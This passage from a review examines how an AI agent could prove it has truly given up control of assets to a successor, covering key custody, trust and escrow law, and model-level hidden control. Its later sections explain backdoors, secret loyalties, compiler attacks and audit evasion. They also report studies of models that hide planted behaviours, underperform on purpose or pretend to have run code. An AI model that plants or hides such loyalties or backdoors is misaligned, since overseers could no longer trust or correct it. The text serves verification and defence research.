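3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

if the risks are independent. B's estimate that A can use the key falls from 90% to about 1%. The price is slower signing and more network traffic, and A' also has to keep working if one machine fails.

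Using processors from different makers adds less independence than using different hosts, because TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors. If A had access to all three machines, having different makers wouldn't protect B. B should therefore first make sure that the hosts have different owners and are under different governments. When the review appeared, nobody had built a network that ran on several hosts in different countries and let a ledger check a signed custody statement from each.

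## Escrow agents, trustees and the law of retained control

A neutral data centre can keep A away from one machine, but it can't hold the lease on a warehouse. A' can't hold the lease either, because a program isn't a legal person and can't own property. Some person or company has to own things on its behalf. Lawyers have long used escrow and trusts to place assets with a third party.

### Handing assets to a third party

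An escrow agent holds assets for two parties and releases them when an agreed event occurs. For example, a house buyer may pay the price to an agent, who passes it on once the seller delivers the deed. In the shared project, A and B could each deposit forty million dollars, and the agent would pay the project's bills from both deposits. Neither side has to commit its money before the other does, because the agent can return A's deposit if B's never arrives.

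A trust can last much longer. A settlor transfers assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner but must use them for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides which beneficiaries to pay and how much. Some trusts also have a protector with powers over the trustee, such as the power to dismiss it. A trust is irrevocable if the settlor has no power to cancel it.

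| | Escrow | Irrevocable trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds title | Depends on the agreement, often the depositor until release | The trustee |
| Who gives instructions | Both parties together | Nobody, apart from anyone with powers under the trust deed |
| What releases the assets | The agreed event, or a joint instruction | A date in the deed, or the trustee's decision |

A could put the warehouse into a trust whose deed requires the trustee to let A' run the computers. The trustee would sign the leases, keep the door keys and pay the bills that A' sends it.

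Escrow suits promises better than threats because the two parties can usually change the instructions together. This does no harm in the shared project, since A can't change anything without B. But suppose A deposits the money for its price war and makes B a party to the agreement. If B stays in the market, both will want to call off the price war and can agree to do so. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to leave. If B isn't a party, A and the escrow agent may be able to change the terms in secret, and the threat is no more credible than a secret contract with a manager.

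With either arrangement, B has to establish that the third party will refuse when A asks for the assets, rather than that A kept no means of retaking them. This is easier to investigate because a bank or trust company has a licence, published accounts and a history of disputes with other clients, whereas a spare key leaves no record.

### When the third party gives way

A could bribe the agent. Suppose a betrayal has a 90% chance of coming to light, and the agent would then lose its entire business, worth $30 million. On average, a betrayal costs the agent $27 million. A can offer $28 million, recover its $40 million and keep the remaining $12 million. If the business were worth $3 billion, no bribe A could afford would be enough, so B should insist on an agent for whom $40 million is a small sum. But an employee with access to the account may be much cheaper to bribe than the company.

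A threat can work on an escrow agent that refuses bribes, particularly if A is a government that can arrest the agent's staff. The agent is safer if it can't release anything without B's signature, because threatening it would then achieve little.

A court can make even an honest agent hand over a power it has kept. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from the Cayman Islands, dealt with a bankrupt businessman named Demirel who had set up two trusts there, holding more than $24 million, and kept the power to revoke them. As the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Mark Arnold Clayton v Melanie Ann Clayton* (2016) recounts, the Privy Council held that this power was "tantamount to ownership" and ordered Demirel to hand it to receivers, who collect a debtor's assets for the creditors. The order did not depend on Demirel wanting the money back. Similarly, A's creditors may be able to use an override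 that A has kept but sincerely means never to use.

Even if A gives up every power over the assets, a court can set aside the transfer under section 423 of England's Insolvency Act if its purpose was to put them out of creditors' reach. If A has large debts, its creditors could therefore undo a genuine handover. A could even plan for this by having an ally pose as a creditor and sue.

A may also control the third party. A separate name and address prove little, as does the word "irrevocable" in a document. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *JSC VTB Bank v Zeno Alois Meier* (2020) describes a foundation called Berenger, whose board passed a resolution in August 2017, backdated to June, "irrevocably excluding" a Mr Skurikhin from its beneficiaries. The trustee of a related settlement excluded him at about the same time and also backdated its resolution. Publishing a hash of each resolution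 on a ledger would have prevented the backdating, but B would still have to consider whether a board that backdates resolutions would also reverse them on request.

### Pugachev's five trusts

In *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), a judge of the High Court of Justice in England examined a handover of this kind. Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, once among Russia's largest private banks. After it failed, the bank and its liquidator claimed that Pugachev owed them more than a billion dollars. He fled Russia in January 2011. That December, a New Zealand solicitor's newly formed company became trustee of a London house that had cost £12 million.

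By 2013 Pugachev had put about $95 million of assets into five such trusts, according to Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017), a summary by the chambers that acted for the bank. In each trust he was the settlor, the protector and one of the discretionary beneficiaries. As protector he could:

- veto the trustee's decisions
- dismiss the trustee "with or without cause"
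- use a power of attorney to move the property to a new trustee.

If a trustee refused to pay Pugachev, he could replace it with one that would. The trustee's right to refuse therefore gave his creditors no protection, just as an agent's refusal does not protect B if A can choose another agent.

The judge, Birss, held that Pugachev could use these powers selfishly, without considering the other beneficiaries. The deeds had therefore never taken the assets away from him, and the bank could claim them. It mattered that Pugachev held all three roles. Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts* reports the judge saying that the result might have been different with somebody else as protector. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* explains that the same power can be personal in one protector's hands and fiduciary in another's, meaning that the holder must use it for the beneficiaries. B therefore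 has to know who holds a power as well as how it is worded.

Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment* describes a clause that would automatically end Pugachev's role as protector if he came "under a disability", which included facing claims from creditors. His son Victor would then take over. The court called this an attempt to make the trusts judgment-proof and rejected it. A could hide an override in a similar way by giving up its password as soon as B asks for an inspection and leaving an ally with another one.

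Birss also ruled that if the deeds did limit Pugachev's powers, the trusts were shams. A trust is a sham if the parties to the deed share an intention to mislead others about who owns the assets. Pugachev meant to keep control throughout, and the solicitor who ran the trustee companies recklessly went along with it.

The evidence for this came from how people had behaved. The headings in that part of the judgment record that:

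- the same people administered trust and non-trust assets interchangeably
- the administration didn't change when property went into the trusts
- the solicitor dealt only with formalities
- people still referred to Pugachev as the beneficial owner afterwards.

B can look for the same signs. If A's old staff still run the warehouse and call A when something breaks, the new name on the lease is weak evidence that A has given up control.

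The ruling surprised many trust lawyers who, according to IFC Review's *Trusts, control freakery and the dangerous game of shams*, had thought it nearly impossible to prove a sham when the settlor had appointed an independent professional trustee from the start. If they were right about the usual case, creditors had been losing to similar arrangements, some of which may also have been shams. Others think Birss went too far in finding that the deeds left Pugachev the owner. Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts* argues that providing a home for the children under a protector's supervision was a sensible aim that English law allows.

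### Clayton's powers

Mark Clayton, who owned a sawmill business in New Zealand, set up a trust in 1999 to hold land that the business used. He was the trust's settlor, sole trustee and a discretionary beneficiary, and had a special role as "Principal Family Member". When his marriage ended, his wife Melanie claimed a share of the trust's assets.

Three courts had considered the trust before the Supreme Court did. The Court of Appeal relied on a single clause, which let Clayton remove discretionary beneficiaries. It thought he could use this clause to become the only beneficiary. The Supreme Court found this was a mistake, because the clause didn't let him remove his two daughters as final beneficiaries, the people who would receive whatever remained when the trust ended.

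But the judges then considered the other clauses. As trustee, Clayton could pay all the capital to any discretionary beneficiary, including himself. The trust was due to end after 80 years, but he could bring the date forward and take everything on that day, leaving his daughters with nothing. Other clauses let him act against the other beneficiaries' interests, or without considering them, even when they conflicted with his own. The judges held that these powers together amounted in effect to a general power of appointment, which allows its holder to give the property to anyone, including themselves.

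The Supreme Court held that the powers counted as property when dividing the couple's assets, and that they were worth as much as everything in the trust after debts. Melanie Clayton's lawyer had argued that if the powers were for sale, Mr Clayton would be unlikely to ask less for them than for the assets. B can value an override in the same way. If A can take back forty million dollars whenever it likes, B can add forty million dollars to the wealth A claims to have.

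The trust wasn't a sham, however. All the courts agreed that Clayton had genuinely intended to create it. His wife pointed out that he knew little about the deed or his duties as trustee, but the Supreme Court thought this showed only that he relied on his advisers. The judges couldn't agree on whether powers this wide left a valid trust, and because the couple had already settled, the court left the question open.

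Clayton's honesty therefore wasn't the issue. A High Court judge who had heard the case earlier wrote of him, "It is what he has the legal power to do that is important". Similarly, A may be sincere and still hand B documents that leave A in control. The override may come from several clauses together, so B could approve a deed like Clayton's if it checks each clause separately and finds nothing alarming.

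The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2024 in *Cooper v Pinney*, a dispute about a farm in a family trust. Edmonds Judd's *Supreme Court*, a law firm's note on the judgment, reports that the court distinguished the case from Clayton's and held that Pinney's powers were not property, emphasising that fiduciary duties limit what a person can do with trust powers. B should be more cautious than the court, because a duty restrains A only if someone would notice a breach and sue, and a beneficiary who is A's ally would not sue.

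### What a court can demand

Anyone with a copy of Clayton's deed could have worked out what it allowed him to do. Pugachev's intentions were harder to determine, and the court had tools for doing so that B lacks.

In 2014 and 2015 the claimants obtained orders freezing Pugachev's assets and requiring disclosure about them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Extending Mareva injunctions to trustees* (2015) reports that the trustee companies, as part of this disclosure, told the court that Pugachev was replacing them with four newly formed companies. Without this disclosure, the claimants might have learned of the replacement too late. In a March 2015 judgment, quoted in a later one published by The National Archives, another judge explained why Pugachev had to face cross-examination about his assets.

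If a witness who should know something doesn't appear for a party, a judge may also infer that the evidence would not have helped that party (*Thakkar v Thakkar & Ors*, National Archives). But the other side must first produce some evidence, however weak, and there may be a good reason for the absence.

B usually can't compel A to produce anything, but it can make disclosure a condition of the deal. It could ask to read the trustee's emails with A, interview the trustee's directors separately, and see who paid for the company's formation. B can treat a refusal as evidence that A has kept control, although an honest A might also refuse in order to protect business secrets. Courts use similar clues to recognise a nominee, an apparent owner who holds property for somebody else. They look at who controls the property, who paid for it, whose interests it serves, and whether the apparent owner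 always obeys another person's instructions.

Even with all these powers, a court can't give B quite what it needs. The judgment against Pugachev came almost six years after the first trust, while B has to decide before it commits its computers. A trustee's victory in court is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because the claimant in a civil case has to show that a sham is more likely than not. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a trust is a sham, the trust survives. B could accept that risk in the harsher price war, where its limit was 79%, but it is far above B's limit of 13% for the mutual handover.

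### Exclusive control in commercial law

Businesses that buy digital assets or lend against them also need to know who controls those assets. There is no way yet to prove that nobody else has a copy of the key, so lawmakers have written rules that don't require that proof.

UNIDROIT (2023), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model rules of private law, adopted principles on digital assets for use in any legal system. They define control as three factual abilities:

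- to obtain substantially all the benefit from the asset
- to prevent others from doing so, which must be an exclusive ability
- to transfer these abilities to another person, which must be exclusive too.

Under these principles, a seller generally can't pass on rights it doesn't have, except to an innocent buyer who obtains control. If A has kept a copy of the successor's key, A could use it to sell the assets to a buyer who knows nothing about the handover. That buyer might be entitled to keep them, leaving the owner with only a claim against A.

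Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American states, takes a similar approach. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*. To control a digital record, a person must have the power to enjoy its benefit and the exclusive powers to keep others from enjoying it and to transfer it. They must also be able to identify themselves as the holder of these powers, and a cryptographic key is enough to do this.

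Under the statute, if a person has the powers to exclude others and to transfer the record, courts presume that those powers are exclusive until someone brings evidence to the contrary. The holder doesn't have to prove that nobody else has a copy of the key.

The word "exclusive" also covers more than B might expect. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints* (2025) explains that a transfer must deprive the previous owner of the power to use the record. But the statute also counts a power as exclusive when the holder shares it with someone else, with a few exceptions, or when software will take it away at a later date. If we treat A' as a person for simplicity, the wording gives these results:

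| Arrangement | Is the power of A' exclusive under the text? | What A can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A' and a neutral bank must both sign | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| A' and A must both sign | No | Block every payment |
| Either A' or A can sign alone | Apparently yes | Take everything |
| A program returns the money to A in 2030 | Yes | Wait until 2030 |

Under the statute, A' does not have exclusive power if it needs the signature of A, who transferred the asset. But if A has a second working key, A' can still act without A, so this exception doesn't apply. A court might object that the drafters didn't mean sharing to include a secret copy of the key, but an arrangement that B would regard as worthless could still pass the legal test.

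The rules also let someone have control through a custodian, as long as the custodian isn't the person who transferred the asset. Excluding the transferor is a sensible safeguard against fake handovers. But a custodian that acknowledges holding the asset for A' has no general duty to confirm this to anyone else, so B would need its own contract with the custodian to be sure of an answer.

The presumption works well for ordinary business. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-107A* applies the same test of control to lenders that take digital assets as security. Suppose one borrower in a hundred keeps a copy of the key and steals back assets worth $100,000. A lender with thousands of such loans expects to lose an average of $1,000 per loan and can add that to its charges. When a borrower steals, the lender has a reason to sue and a payment to investigate. Requiring every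 lender to prove exclusivity beforehand would prevent these loans.

B can't spread its risk over thousands of handovers, and after a bad one it may have no computers left to recover with. The presumption also isn't evidence, because it applies whether or not A has kept a copy. It determines who wins in court when nobody can prove anything, which is the situation B wants to avoid.

### Arbitrators and promise-holders

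Courts and banks may be of little use to very capable AI systems, which could outwit them or operate beyond their reach. Leskelä suggests that such systems could build their own arbitrator, far more capable than any of the systems themselves and probably without goals of its own. It would only check whether a system means what it promises, without punishing anyone. The systems would build it together and watch one another's work so that none could secretly bias it.

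A reliable arbitrator could examine A's internal workings while asking whether A had kept a copy of the key. This would reveal what A knows, which no search can do, so B wouldn't have to look everywhere a copy might be hidden. But A could have asked an ally to make a copy and then erased its own memory of the request.

It is also unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä points out that, despite years of work, people still can't make sense of most of what happens in a worm with only 302 neurons. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on A's history and small inconsistencies in A's behaviour, much as Birss did with Pugachev. The parties would also have to keep funding the arbitrator's growth as they improved, and could spend more on it than they gain from their agreements. Leskelä thinks this might matter less if they need the arbitrator only for an unstable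 early period, by the end of which the most valuable agreements are in place.

AI companies, safety organisations or AI systems themselves could set up an arbitrator in advance. A single agent that others already trust might also set one up for profit, but B would then have to trust that agent much as it would an escrow agent. If A and B build the arbitrator together and A is much more capable than B, A may be able to hide something in it even while B is watching.

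Leskelä's less demanding alternative is a network of agents that trust one another for different reasons. A and B may be unable to read each other, but C might share many components with A and a long history with B, and could vouch for each to the other. Trust weakens with each link. If each link is 95% reliable and failures are independent, two links are about 90% reliable and three about 86%, just short of what B needs for the mutual handover.

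Cleo Nardo's proposal concerns promises that humans make to AI systems. An AI might agree to do useful, safe work now in return for something later, but it would have reason to doubt that the company would keep its word. Under Nardo's scheme, trusted people would hold the promise, so the AI wouldn't have to rely on the company alone. Here the AI is the verifier, and the humans have to show that they can't withhold what they promised.

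One objection is that the scheme depends on the honesty of a small group with too little institutional accountability to make enforcement likely. An AI can't sue if the group breaks its commitments, and few outsiders would have a reason to sue on the AI's behalf. A well-known group with a reputation to protect is still better than an anonymous one, and AI training text contains plenty of evidence about such people.

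The AI also has to know that these people really made the promise. In a discussion of such deals, one participant noted that a company that filters and edits everything an AI reads can easily deceive it. An AI with free access to the internet would be harder to fool, because faking a video call with a promise-holder takes much more work than faking an email. But that freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor, so the humans would give up some safety to make their promise more believable.

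## Control hidden inside the successor

The solicitor who ran Pugachev's trusts held legal title to everything in them and still went along with Pugachev. A designed A' and may have designed it to obey, so A could keep control in the same way even if A' holds every key, no copies survive, and a neutral company guards the machine.

### Orders, triggers and loyalties

A could have set A' up to obey secret messages that only A can write, perhaps hidden in the wording of an ordinary invoice. A could then give A' any order, including ones A hadn't thought of at the time of the handover.

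A trigger gives A less freedom. A' follows its published strategy until it meets a particular input or event, then does something A chose in advance, such as paying all the money to a certain address. If A can set off the trigger, for example by emailing a certain phrase, it has an override, but one that can only set off that action. If the trigger is a date or the price of copper, A can't decide anything after the handover, so it has no override in the strict sense. But A' isn't running its published strategy, so fidelity fails. If the hidden behaviour returns the money to A, irrevocability fails too, as with the shopkeeper's time lock.

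Or A' may have the same goals as A. It could decide that A would make better use of the forty million dollars and give the money back without being asked. This isn't an override either, because A isn't directing A', but B loses just as much.

B can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if A changed its mind. Suppose that a week after the handover, A decides to move from computing into shipping. A successor with a command channel would buy ships when A told it to. One with a trigger would buy them only if A had planned for this in advance. One that had inherited A's old aims would keep competing for the computing market and might refuse to give A any money. But a successor that is loyal to A, and wants whatever A currently wants, would buy ships as soon as it learned of A's new plans, even from a newspaper, so A could still control it without a secret channel.

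| What A built into A' | What A can do after the handover | Is it an override? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A command channel | Order anything | Yes |
| A trigger that A can set off | Start one fixed behaviour | Yes |
| A trigger that A can't set off | Wait | No, but fidelity fails |
| Loyalty to A | Let its wishes be known | Yes |
| A's aims at the time | Nothing | No, but fidelity fails if the published strategy omits them |

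*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes a similar distinction. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour, whereas in a secret loyalty the attacker sets a general goal, such as advancing somebody's interests, and the model works out what serves it in each situation. This takes more ability, because the model has to know who that person is, notice opportunities and judge the risk of getting caught. A successor that can negotiate with B and run a warehouse may well have that ability.

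Shared aims between A and its successor aren't suspicious in themselves. In Dai's answer to the problem of who transfers first, if B stays out, A' acts exactly as A would, and B can read this in the published strategy. B worries about aims and instructions that A left out of that strategy.

### The compiler argument

B could read the successor's source code, then use a reproducible build to show that the running program came from that source. But both steps rely on a compiler to translate source code into machine instructions, and the compiler may not translate it faithfully.

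*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly added code to two programs. According to the summary in *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, when the compiler translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a backdoor for Thompson. When it translated its own source code, it added the code that inserts the backdoor and the code that copies both behaviours into later compilers. The source code of both programs could therefore be clean, and anyone who used this compiler to rebuild itself from clean source would get another compromised compiler.

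Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) recounts that Thompson used a backdoored compiler to log in to a victim's system without a password. The victim never noticed, even after inspecting the machine instructions, because the compiler had also altered the tool used to inspect them. A reproducible build wouldn't have helped, because two parties using the same compromised compiler would get identical backdoored files with matching hashes.

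Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson could have tampered with any program that handles other programs, or even with a processor's microcode, and tampering is harder to find at lower levels.

For two decades many people thought there was no defence. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed one that needs a second, unrelated compiler:

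1. B translates the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code says.
2. B uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. B compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

An untampered compiler reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source code. The new compiler follows the same rules, so it should produce the same file from that source. If the suspect compiler contains instructions that aren't in its source, the files will differ. The unrelated compiler can be old and slow, as long as nobody has rigged it in the same way, and B can choose it after A has delivered everything.

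The test works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so B still has to read that source and the source of A'. B then knows which program it is dealing with, but may not know what the program will do.

### Rice's theorem and how to avoid it

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever pays A. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

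No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay A. If B had such a checker, B could take any program P that makes no payments and write a new program that runs P and then pays A. The new program pays A only if P finishes, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

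B can still use a checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know", and refuse to deal with any successor that gets "don't know". This excludes many harmless programs, but an honest A can avoid the problem by writing A' so that the checker can analyze it. For example, A' could have a fixed limit on every loop, no way to change itself, and one short routine that checks the recipient of every payment against a list. A can also supply a mathematical proof that A' has the right property. Finding the proof may be hard, but A does that work, and B's computer only has to check each step.

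The proof covers only the statement that A proved. A program that provably never pays A may still pay A's brother, so B should ask for a proof that A' pays only the suppliers on an agreed list.

Neural networks pose a different difficulty. A network with a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle B could test it on every possible input, but there are too many to test. If the input is a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages. Reading the network doesn't help much either, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusted until the answers were good, and nobody wrote them to be understood.

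### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some trained models can contain a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to people who don't qualify for loans.

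In A's handover, A corresponds to the company and B to the bank. If A' uses such a model to decide which payment requests to accept, A would have a narrow command channel, because it could get the money by asking for $1,000,000.37 instead of $1,000,000.

"Undetectable" means that no efficient test can tell a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two levels of access:

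| What the inspector sees | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| All the weights and the training data | Random Fourier features (a method that learns from randomly chosen features of the data) and simple networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about finding patterns in noise are hard |

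An inspector who sees only the model's answers can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A dishonest trainer can also hide a backdoor from an inspector who sees everything, by using the agreed method and data and tampering only with the random numbers that the method starts from. B could therefore examine the whole model and a complete account of its training, find nothing wrong, and have little more reason to believe that A was honest.

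The one-hidden-layer networks are far simpler than a modern AI system. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input at random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

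In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, an inspector with unlimited computing power has at most a small advantage over guessing. The advantage shrinks roughly with the square root of the compression, so compressing the input a hundred times more strongly makes it about ten times smaller. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can find inputs that fool the model even better than the trainer's own inputs do. They suggest a harmless use for their own backdoor, in which a trainer could prove that it made the model by revealing that it knows the secret.

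These proofs only partly cover language models. One construction hides a trigger in a language model that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the backdoor isn't fully undetectable, so an inspector might still notice that something is there. Another construction gives stronger guarantees, but Bogdanov and colleagues explain that it requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs. A' probably wouldn't be a model of that kind, and if it were, B would have good reason to ask why. So the proofs show that B can't treat an inspection as conclusive just because it was thorough, though they don't show that inspecting an ordinary language model must fail.

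### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how B could remove a backdoor that it can't detect, just as people wash their hands without first looking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose B wants to add 1,234 and 5,678 and fears that this is one of the bad cases. It picks a random number, say 4,001, and asks the program three other questions:

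- 1,234 + 4,001 = 5,235
- 5,678 − 4,001 = 1,677
- 5,235 + 1,677 = 6,912

The random number cancels out, so B gets the sum it wanted without asking for it directly. The three answers are all correct together about 61% of the time (0.85³). B can repeat this with new random numbers, and after a hundred or so attempts the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Corrupting the program's answer to 1,234 + 5,678 would not help an attacker.

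Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers come close to certain mathematical patterns, including linear functions, polynomials and small decision trees. B doesn't need access to the weights or have to assume the model is honest, but it must know that the right answers follow such a pattern. That is plausible for predicting an electricity bill, but much less so for deciding how to respond to a rival, where B can't break the question into random ones and add up the answers.

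The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to every input, so that a payment request finely altered to trigger a backdoor no longer does so. This fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and designs the backdoor to work despite it. Some backdoors also survive further training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, presents a result more favourable to B for backdoors that come only from mislabelled training examples. If a training process can learn the hidden rule from a number of examples, B can run the same process on equally many examples and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for B to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

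However, B would need inputs that trigger the backdoor, and A won't provide them. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly. If A fears that an outsider has corrupted its data, the result is therefore more useful to A than to B, which fears A itself.

### Watching the training

If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, B can watch A train it, as in Freeman's joint construction. A must not choose the random numbers used in training alone, since tampering with them can be enough to hide control in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the verifier could supply the numbers, or that several servers could generate them together. Dai's programs would also have to generate random numbers together to hold a lottery.

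B also has to know that A used those numbers and the agreed data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes giving a complete record of the training to a data centre that both sides trust, which then repeats parts of it. This can confirm almost everything about a training run, including the model's design, settings and data. But different types of processor round numbers differently, so an honest rerun can end with different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer supply extra information that lets the auditor remove these differences. The auditor can then find the exact step at which two runs diverge.

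Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, designed a cheaper method. At each training step, the system records a short fingerprint of the weights and the data, and chains the records together with hashes. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that they give the recorded result. Suppose it repeats 5% of them. If A cheats in only one step, the chance of catching it is 5%, but if A cheats in a hundred, the chance is

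1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

One step might be enough for A if it could change a few weights a lot. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints so that a change to only a few weights shows up in them. A change that doesn't show up has to be spread over many weights, so it is easier to notice when the system repeats a step. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

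The fast version runs a scrambled program on the trainer's own computer and assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify how it works. Liu and Sharma built it for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, where that assumption is reasonable. The assumption is riskier when the trainer has as much at stake as A. They also describe a version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead.

Even perfect observation proves only that A followed the declared procedure. If A chose that procedure because it knows more about training than B does, B has to judge whether the procedure or the data would give A hidden control.

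### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) made this problem prominent in discussions of AI and political power with *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They warn that the head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the law and the public but secretly serve that person. For example, military robots could pass every security test and later take part in a coup.

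The loyalty could also spread. A chief executive could tell AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to the one after it. So B may need to check more than once. If A' later replaces itself with a better system, B has to check the replacement too, and by then A' may be better at hiding things than B is at finding them.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of later work, sorts loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has. At one extreme, a model takes one fixed action when its input contains a password. At the other, it looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses how to use them.

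Something similar can arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A successor that knows A built it might likewise favour A without being instructed to, and A could then sincerely deny having planted anything.

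### What audits have found

To test how well auditors can detect hidden aims, researchers plant some in a model and ask others to look for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such models, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, making up citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

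The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many text openings for the suspect to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the suspect's internal activity did worse on average, sometimes because the auditor misread or ignored useful clues they had found.

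The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Better tools can change these figures quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new way of pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty. In the models trained on written descriptions of the planted behaviours, this method found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. However, these groups of models were already the easier ones to audit.

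Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming in tests.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a case closer to B's problem. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour a particular politician by encouraging users to take extreme actions, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations with such users and almost never otherwise. The auditors could only exchange text with the models and could not see their weights.

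Auditors used five standard techniques to look for a model's secret loyalty to a politician. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which users would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, direct questioning of the three models revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

B is in a better position than most auditors because it already suspects A, so it has a name to test. At a success rate of 10%, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one confirmed case if they are independent. Even one would be strong evidence, because the untrained models never showed the loyalty in these tests. But the same auditors succeeded at most once in 30 attempts on three other models, whose training data contained more harmless conversations. B would also be testing the wrong name if A made its successor loyal to an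 ally.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data came from the loyalty training, so did five of the seven conversations with the worst rating. When the share was about 3%, one of the three conversations with the worst rating came from the loyalty training. These are small numbers, but one clear example would be enough for B to start an investigation. However, the research agenda warns that models can also pick up traits from data that looks innocent.

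Other methods need access to the model itself. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) take a copy of a model and briefly train a small part of it on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished five specially made models from honest versions, which ten kinds of trick question had failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from.

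The method can work without an honest version for comparison. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model pretended 64% as much as it did with full training. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the model isn't known to have.

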